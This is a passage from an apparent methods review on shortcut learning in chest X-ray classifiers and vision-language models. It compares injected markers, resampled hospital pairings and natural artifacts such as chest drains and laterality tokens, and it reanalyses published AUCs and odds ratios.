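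A flip rate of zero doesn't prove that a vision-language model is robust. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR radiographs. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed, so no marker could have changed its answers. Four others did use the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped in a radiograph with the opposite label. Anyone measuring a marker's effect on a vision-language model should first run this swap to check whether the model responds to the disease at all.

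### Design choices that decide the result

Shrinking an image can erase a marker before it reaches the network. If a letter 24 pixels high and 16 wide, with ink covering a third of that box, is added to a radiograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it is about five pixels high at 224 by 224 and perhaps still legible. At 32 by 32, the size in the pneumonia benchmark from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, it fits into a single pixel and keeps at most an eighth of its contrast. The letter is then illegible, but the network may still learn that this pixel tends to be slightly brighter in sick patients. A small network trained to tell marked from unmarked images at the final resolution can test whether the marker has survived. Adding the text after resizing avoids the problem.

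Random cropping during training, a common way of making networks less sensitive to position, can also cut off a marker in the corner. If the marker is an "R" and many radiographs already carry an "R", the dataset contains far more markers than the researcher added. The table shows how each case changes a design with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, assuming that the cropping and existing text are unrelated to the diagnosis and that the network cannot tell real letters from added ones.

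| | Sick with visible text | Healthy with visible text | Effect of text on odds | Effect of no text on odds | AUC from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Cropping removes one marker in five | 72% | 8% | × 9 | × 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Half of all images already carry the text | 95% | 55% | × 1.7 | × 0.11 | 0.70 |

Cropping removes some markers, so a missing marker is less informative about the diagnosis, while a visible one is as informative as before. Text already in the images makes the presence of text less informative, so only an image without any text is strong evidence about the diagnosis. In both cases, a paper that reports the intended probabilities overstates the correlation available to the network.

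The marker's position also matters, because a marker that covers part of the lungs or heart hides evidence of disease, and the two versions of an image then differ in more than the marker. The slanting dark area in the experiments by Sun and colleagues carries this risk, because the lower part of a chest X-ray often includes the bottom of the heart, which helps to show whether the heart is enlarged. Running both versions of each image through a model trained on clean images would show how much of the score change comes from hidden anatomy.

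A fixed string in a fixed place is the easiest design to build, but its results are the hardest to generalise because the network can learn that one pattern of bright pixels. A flip rate measured with it is therefore little guide to the effect of other text. With many strings, fonts and positions, the researcher can hold some back for testing. If unfamiliar strings flip as many diagnoses as familiar ones, the network responds to text in general.

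Most of these experiments also mark some images and leave others blank, so the network only has to detect whether a mark is present. Real radiographs usually carry a token at both hospitals, but in different styles. A more realistic experiment would put text on every image, with one style on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy and another style on the rest. The network would then have to distinguish the styles, because the presence of text would not predict the diagnosis.

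### Are artificial markers too easy to learn?

Bold white initials in the same corner of every marked image are a much simpler clue than most things in a radiograph. A network that relies on them might be less likely to rely on anything in real data. Palepu and Beam concede that their associations were probably stronger than those in a typical dataset. They expect the findings to hold for weaker associations, but they tested only one strength.

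The researcher can make the marker harder to learn by shrinking it, lowering its opacity or varying its text and position. *X-Mark* (2026), which goes furthest in making markers less visible, adds watermarks to CheXpert images so that a dataset's owner can later prove that someone trained on it. It scores the watermarks on how reliably a trained network responds to them and how little they change the look of the image. A marker's visibility to people and its influence on a network are therefore separate quantities, and a benchmark should report both.

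A marker that networks always detect is realistic in one respect, because they can also identify a radiograph's hospital almost without error. However, a small marker does not reproduce how widely the hospital signal is spread over the image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared local and diffuse shortcuts in CheXpert and other datasets. They found that noise over the whole image affected the earlier layers of a network, while a coloured square affected the later ones. This is another reason why a remedy for one kind of shortcut may fail on the other.

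Tuning an artificial marker requires a target, and nobody appears to have calibrated one to the effect of real tokens. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) made the closest measurement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks on COVID-19 images collected from publications and websites, with NIH radiographs as the negative cases, then swapped the laterality tokens between one positive and one negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million.

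As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the token did. Judging by the reported P value, four raised the negative image's score more than the token did, perhaps because those patches overlapped the token or carried other traces of the source.

These numbers cannot serve as a general target because they come from a single pair of images, and because the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training, so there was no limit to how much weight the network should give the token. A proper calibration would repeat the swap on hundreds of pairs, with a network trained at a known correlation between hospital and diagnosis. The researcher would then train a second network on artificial markers at the same correlation, and adjust the markers' size, opacity and variety until the changes in log-odds had a similar average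 and spread to those in the first network.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) also compared real and artificial shortcuts, by measuring how confident a model called MedCLIP was at each layer. They concluded that real shortcuts behave much like the artificial ones of Boland and colleagues. The evidence for text markers is thin, because the PadChest radiographs from one maker's scanners also carry an "R" in the corner, so the effect of the letter cannot be separated from that of the scanner. In addition, only four of those test images showed a pneumothorax, the diagnosis for which the pattern appeared.

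## Controlled designs compared with naturally occurring artifacts

Controlled benchmarks use resampled hospital images or artificial markers in place of the artifacts that ordinary clinical work leaves in radiographs, such as a chest drain, burnt-in text or the look of a bedside scanner. With a controlled nuisance feature, researchers know which images contain it, can set how strongly it predicts the diagnosis, and can collect enough images that go against this correlation. The feature also has no medical meaning, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. Each of these advantages has exceptions, and in those cases a natural artifact may be the better test.

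### Knowing which images carry the artifact

In a pooled dataset, every image comes with the hospital's name. Chest drains, the tubes that let air or fluid out of the chest, are usually not recorded, so someone has to look for them. Pedersen and colleagues studied drains in ChestX-ray14 as a clue to pneumothorax. Non-experts had labelled drains by hand in 3,709 images with a pneumothorax. For images without a pneumothorax, the team used the output of a network trained on those manual labels. Of five images they checked themselves, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

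The overall counts are also doubtful. In the test set, the labels report a drain in 1,692 of 2,665 images with a pneumothorax (63%) and in 10,494 of 22,931 without one (46%). The second figure seems far too high. The network was trained only on patients with a pneumothorax, and it may have mistaken other tubes for drains. By these labels, the odds of a drain are 2.1 times as high with a pneumothorax as without. If the true share without a pneumothorax were 5%, the odds would be 33 times as high. Labelling errors can therefore make a natural correlation look far weaker than it is.

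Hospital names avoid this problem, but they don't show which pixels carry the signal. Compton and colleagues trained networks to tell four public datasets apart from a square cut out of the centre of each image. Accuracy was 99.4% with a square of 128 by 128 pixels and still 73.0% with 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. With the smaller square, a network could also separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. A patch that small in the middle of the chest is very unlikely to contain a laterality token. However, this split matches the file formats, since the team used JPEG versions of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, while ChestX-ray14 and PadChest come as PNG files. Some of the signal may therefore come from how the datasets were prepared for release.

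Researchers can test whether a model depends on the hospital by varying the correlation between hospital and diagnosis, without knowing which pixels identify the hospital. To remove the cause of that dependence, they need to know where it is in the image. Annotations can give the location of a chest drain, but with an injected marker, researchers know both its exact location and exactly which images contain it.

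### How strong natural correlations are

Several benchmarks pair 90% of each class with one hospital, and a sceptic may object that real data are never so lopsided. To test this, natural datasets and benchmarks need a common scale. At strength ρ, the odds of pneumonia are ρ/(1 − ρ) at one hospital and (1 − ρ)/ρ at the other. The odds ratio (OR) between the hospitals is therefore

OR = (ρ / (1 − ρ))², which gives ρ = √OR / (1 + √OR)

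The odds ratio suits this purpose because, apart from sampling error, it stays the same when a researcher discards healthy images at random to equalise the classes or uses fewer images from one hospital. The first row of the table applies the formula to the counts of Zech and colleagues, and the rows for the other natural pairs apply it to the prevalences that Compton and colleagues list for the four public datasets.

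| Hospitals or datasets | Diagnosis | Odds ratio | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH | pneumonia | 43 | 0.87 |
| CheXpert and PadChest | pneumothorax | 33 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert and PadChest | edema | 28 | 0.84 |
| MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 | pneumonia | 5.5 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | pneumonia | 2.9 | 0.63 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | cardiomegaly | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Benchmark with a 90/10 pairing | any | 81 | 0.90 |

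The objection fails for Mount Sinai and the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in that pool and the NIH supplied 80% of the others, so the natural correlation is almost as strong as in a 90/10 benchmark. Part of the correlation comes from the labels, because the program that extracted them from Mount Sinai's reports marked a disease as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

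The objection is much stronger for the public datasets. The six pairs of datasets and nine labels give 54 combinations, with a median equivalent strength of 0.62 and a maximum of 0.85. The pneumonia benchmark built from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert has an odds ratio of 81, compared with 2.9 in the original data. A researcher can build a milder version, but results from the 90/10 version do not show what would happen if someone simply merged the two datasets.

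### What the natural pool did to a classifier

The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on the full Mount Sinai and NIH pool did much better on pooled test images, with an AUC of 0.931, than within either hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, but this does not establish that most of the classifier's pooled performance came from recognizing the hospital. The two models each trained at a single hospital are a useful check, because neither could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia.

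| Trained on | AUC within Mount Sinai | AUC within NIH | Pooled AUC | Sick at Mount Sinai ranked above healthy at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | about 90% |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | about 80% |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | practically 100% |
| Hospital name only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the pooled and within-hospital AUCs. Of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, 73% combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, 18% come from Mount Sinai alone and 7% from the NIH alone. The remaining pairs, less than 2%, combine a sick patient from the NIH with a healthy one from Mount Sinai and hardly affect the result. Subtracting the within-hospital contributions from the pooled AUC leaves the share of mixed pairs that the model ranked correctly.

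The combined model ranked nearly all of these mixed pairs correctly, as a model that used the hospital would. But the Mount Sinai model, which had never seen an NIH image, also ranked about 90% of them correctly. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly too ill to leave the ward, so their lungs may have looked much worse than those of healthy NIH patients. The Mount Sinai model may also have given NIH images lower scores for some technical reason. Either way, the best estimate of what the correlation added to the pooled AUC is the rise from 0.862 to 0.931. That increase is real but much smaller than the comparison with 0.861 suggests.

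### When each class has its own source

Some natural datasets have a stronger correlation between hospital and diagnosis than any 90/10 benchmark. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another, which corresponds to ρ = 1. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this practice in the networks they probed by swapping laterality tokens, using 408 positive images and 112,120 negative ones. They also tested the networks on images from the Valencia region of Spain, with positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and negatives from PadChest, and reported that half of the predictive performance disappeared.

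They also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region and one research team had published them. These networks also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on the other. PadChest images come from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ images from several, and the two sets were collected in different periods, so the source still predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

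The team checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained in a version of the Spanish test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes a difference in labelling a less likely cause. When the team edited one negative image by moving the collarbones and shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700.

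DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 classifier's performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reason that half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and that some of the remainder may depend on shortcuts that also work there. For example, networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much of the performance came from signs of disease. A model can also lose performance at a new hospital because the patients differ, and a network's ability to recognise sex does not show that the classifier used it.

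A controlled test would have been more conclusive, but resampling cannot produce one from data like these, which contain no images that break the link between source and diagnosis. The team also notes that a popular family of remedies, training a model to ignore the source, cannot work here because the model would have to ignore everything linked to the source, including the disease.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 datasets using networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. This suggests that the problem with the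 Spanish images came largely from pairing BIMCV's positives with another collection's negatives, though the tests covered only a few kinds of shortcut.

### Harm at natural strengths

The best evidence that natural correlations matter, even if they are typically closer to 0.6 than to 0.9, comes from the experiments in which Compton and colleagues added a second hospital's data. They engineered no correlation, and worst-group accuracy still fell in 43% of the 108 settings.

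Extra data also has benefits, which partly hide the harm. When the team cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, accuracy was lower than with one hospital's data in 51% of settings. When they also made the target disease, such as pneumonia, equally common at both hospitals, accuracy was lower in only 16%. This 35-percentage-point difference is the clearest sign in this study that the natural correlation does damage. When they balanced the disease rates without limiting the size, accuracy was lower in 27% of settings.

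In 92 of the 108 settings, the combined model did worst on a group where guessing from the hospital would give the wrong diagnosis. Median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for cardiomegaly. This pattern fits a model that uses the hospital as a shortcut, but it also has a simpler cause. A model trained on a rare disease misses most sick patients, particularly at the hospital where the disease is rarer, and those patients form one of the groups that the hospital rule gets wrong. Benchmarks with balanced classes remove this second cause, which is one of their advantages over natural pools.

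### Finding enough conflicting images

Naturally occurring datasets can contain too few of the images that a test needs most. In the PadChest test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 82 of 21,770 images show a pneumothorax, and one of the two scanner makers accounts for only four of those. If a model got three of the four right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 19% to 99%. The reversed pneumonia test set has 180 images in each conflicting cell, so at the same accuracy of 75%, the interval would run from 69% to 81%.

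*SynthFair* (2025) makes a similar case for a semi-synthetic dataset of medical images. It argues that small subgroups make bias audits difficult, and practically unfeasible for combinations of patient attributes.

Resampling can change the correlation ρ between hospital and diagnosis, but it cannot add patients. A hospital that has four sick patients can contribute at most four sick patients to the benchmark, whatever the value of ρ. Injected markers avoid this limit because a researcher can put a marker on any image, including every healthy one.

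A more common complaint is that a fully reversed correlation almost never occurs in a clinic. Defenders of the design can correctly answer that it is a stress test, and that the straight-line formula gives the accuracy at any intermediate strength. But that calculation can change which method looks best, as it does for the pneumonia benchmark built from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| Strength in the test data | Standard training | Weighting by the border |
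|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as in training) | 89% | 75% |
| 0.63 (natural strength for these datasets) | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 (no correlation) | 63% | 68% |
| 0.1 (reversed) | 37% | 61% |

The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation strength of about 0.6, and standard training is more accurate than weighting only above that. At the natural strength they are practically tied, so weighting's 24-point lead on the reversed set would bring no benefit if the link between hospital and pneumonia stayed as it is in the public data. These figures assume equally common classes and models trained at 0.9. A developer who trained on the unaltered data would probably get a network that relied less on the hospital. Still, a benchmark that reports only the reversed score omits the accuracy that weighting loses when the correlation is strong. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how likely the link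 is to weaken or reverse at the next hospital.

### A drain is a sign of treatment

An injected marker has no clinical meaning by design, whereas a chest drain is there because a doctor has already found something to treat, often a pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that had learned to detect pneumothorax from drains might miss it in patients arriving at an emergency department, who have not yet been treated and so have no drain. They add that such models may "generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

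External testing does not reliably reveal that a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Doctors at other hospitals also treat pneumothorax with drains, so the correlation holds there and the model's score stays high. By the definition based on new data, the correlation is hardly spurious. However, it fails between a patient's arrival and treatment, when the pneumothorax is present but the drain is not.

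Most controlled benchmarks test whether a model still performs well when the correlation changes, which is a serious limit. The correlation between chest drains and pneumothorax may never change, yet a model that relies on drains can still be useless for the patients who need it, those with a pneumothorax and no drain. The natural test is to measure performance on these patients.

That test is hard to interpret because doctors do not insert drains at random. Patients with a large pneumothorax are more likely to get one, so those without a drain may have less visible disease. A drain can also have removed most of the air by the time of the X-ray, which would make the treated patients harder to diagnose. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The gap is consistent with a shortcut, but some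 of it could come from differences in pneumothorax size. A randomly assigned marker avoids this ambiguity because it is unrelated to the size of the pneumothorax.

Their MedCLIP result shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They had drain labels for the healthy images too, so each AUC apparently compares sick and healthy patients with the same drain status. Drains cannot help a model rank patients within such a group, so even a model that relied heavily on drains could show a small gap between the two AUCs.

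The argument that the correlated feature has no medical meaning holds only partly when that feature is the hospital, because patients and labels also differ between hospitals. Among the controlled designs, the argument holds fully only for markers and other artificial changes to the image.

### Tests that set no correlation

Another group of tests covers parts of natural images. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for vision-language models that write radiology reports. They started from two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, in which boxes mark the location of each disease, and labelled every box with one of CheXpert's categories. They then compared the reports generated for each image before and after covering chosen regions.

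The comparison separates direct shortcuts from contextual ones. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a disease after the researchers have covered the evidence for it. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a fully visible disease because the researchers have covered a different one nearby. Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcut behaviour varied a lot between models and datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on clean images did not necessarily base their findings most on the right regions.

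This design does not require hospital names, a chosen correlation strength or a guess about which artifact is responsible. However, a direct shortcut shows only that something outside the box was enough for the diagnosis. That could be a drain, the look of images from a particular scanner, or a sign of the same disease that the box missed. A contextual shortcut may not be a fault either, because diseases occur together for medical reasons. A radiologist who sees fluid around the lungs has reason to look more closely for an enlarged heart.

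Covering part of an image can also mislead a model. In the experiments with attention heads, a flat grey square drew attention to the corner. Lotfinia and colleagues covered irrelevant regions as well as relevant ones in their audit of vision-language models. Covering an irrelevant region can serve as a control, because a model that reacts equally when either kind of region is covered is probably reacting to the patch itself.

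ShortKIT-ML (2026), an open-source toolkit with more than 20 methods for finding and reducing shortcuts, works from a model's internal activations instead of the images. Its published benchmark data are natural and consist of activations for 2,000 CheXpert images, 1,491 MIMIC-CXR images and 10,000 celebrity portraits, along with attributes of the people shown, such as sex and age. The data card lists no injected markers and no set correlation between hospital and diagnosis. The toolkit's *Detection Methods Overview* mentions synthetic data only for training an optional classifier that combines the results of several detection methods.

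A controlled benchmark would be a useful addition to the toolkit because some of its methods test what information a model encodes, not whether the model uses it. One method trains a classifier to predict a patient group from the model's activations, and the example in the documentation treats an accuracy of 94.2% as high risk. If applied to hospitals, this test would flag every disease model that Compton and colleagues trained, including those trained at a single hospital. Nobody can tell from natural data alone how many such warnings are false. Models trained at known correlation strengths, from 0.5 upwards, would show whether the risk rating rises with reliance on the shortcut.

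### Whether controlled results carry over

A method that does well on a controlled benchmark may not do well against natural artifacts. Comparing Pedersen et al. with Boland et al. comes closest to a direct test, but the comparison concerns how deep in a network shortcuts appear, not how well any remedy works.

Boland and colleagues added noise and squares that were correlated with the label in training but evenly distributed across both classes in validation and testing. Pedersen and colleagues used MedCLIP with its weights frozen and attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths. They measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low up to the 13th of 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for sick patients and stayed below 0.25 for healthy ones. Pedersen and colleagues interpreted this late rise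 as matching the result for the artificial squares, which had also shown up in later layers.

The match is weak evidence that the network used drains to predict pneumothorax. Confidence rose for sick patients with and without a drain, so the network may have recognised the disease itself at that depth. Among healthy patients, predictions were more confident when there was a drain, but confidence was measured as distance from 0.5, so the drain could have pushed the prediction towards pneumothorax or away from it. The study also had no second model trained on data in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated. For cardiomegaly in PadChest, the team compared scanner makers and found no pattern that resembled a shortcut.

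Some controlled findings recur in natural pools, which is better indirect evidence. In both settings, performance falls more for pneumonia than for easier diagnoses, balancing usually helps, and the strength of the correlation affects performance. In the natural pools of Compton and colleagues, predictions from a simple model based on the disease and the ratio of its prevalence at the two hospitals correlated at 0.57 with the measured changes in worst-group accuracy. The correlation was 0.74 for the benefit of balancing.

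The net effect on performance carries over less well from controlled designs to natural data. Imbalance seemed to lower performance in Indiana when the cohorts were equally large, yet the model trained on the whole natural pool did well there even though that pool was imbalanced. A controlled experiment can therefore show that a correlation is harmful without showing that developers should avoid data that contains it.

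Method rankings are the results least certain to carry over from controlled benchmarks to natural artifacts. Testing this would require training the same methods on a controlled benchmark and on a dataset with a natural artifact and reliable labels, then comparing the two rankings. With only six methods, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 or higher to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a convincing study would need more methods.

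### Which design suits which question

| Question | Suitable design | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce reliance on the hospital? | Resampled hospitals, with both pairings | Patients and labels differ between hospitals |
| How much does a mark change one model's answer? | Paired images with and without an injected marker | Other marks may have a different effect |
| Is it worth adding another hospital's data? | A natural pool, scored by hospital and diagnosis | A rare disease also lowers worst-group accuracy |
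| Will a model find an untreated pneumothorax? | Natural images without a drain | The drain labels must be reliable |
| Does a reported finding depend on the diseased area? | Covering annotated regions | The covering may itself look abnormal |
| Will a model work at the next hospital? | An external test set | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals go unnoticed |

Some questions call for a controlled correlation with a naturally occurring artifact. A researcher who has good drain labels can treat the drain as the nuisance variable and resample by it, as others do by hospital, to set how strongly it correlates with the diagnosis. Based on its existing labels, the ChestX-ray14 test set would yield a set of 2,162 images with the usual correlation reversed. It would contain 973 images of a pneumothorax without a drain, 973 of a drain without a pneumothorax, 108 with both and 108 with neither. Radiologists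 would have to check the labels first, starting with the 10,494 images that supposedly show a drain without a pneumothorax.
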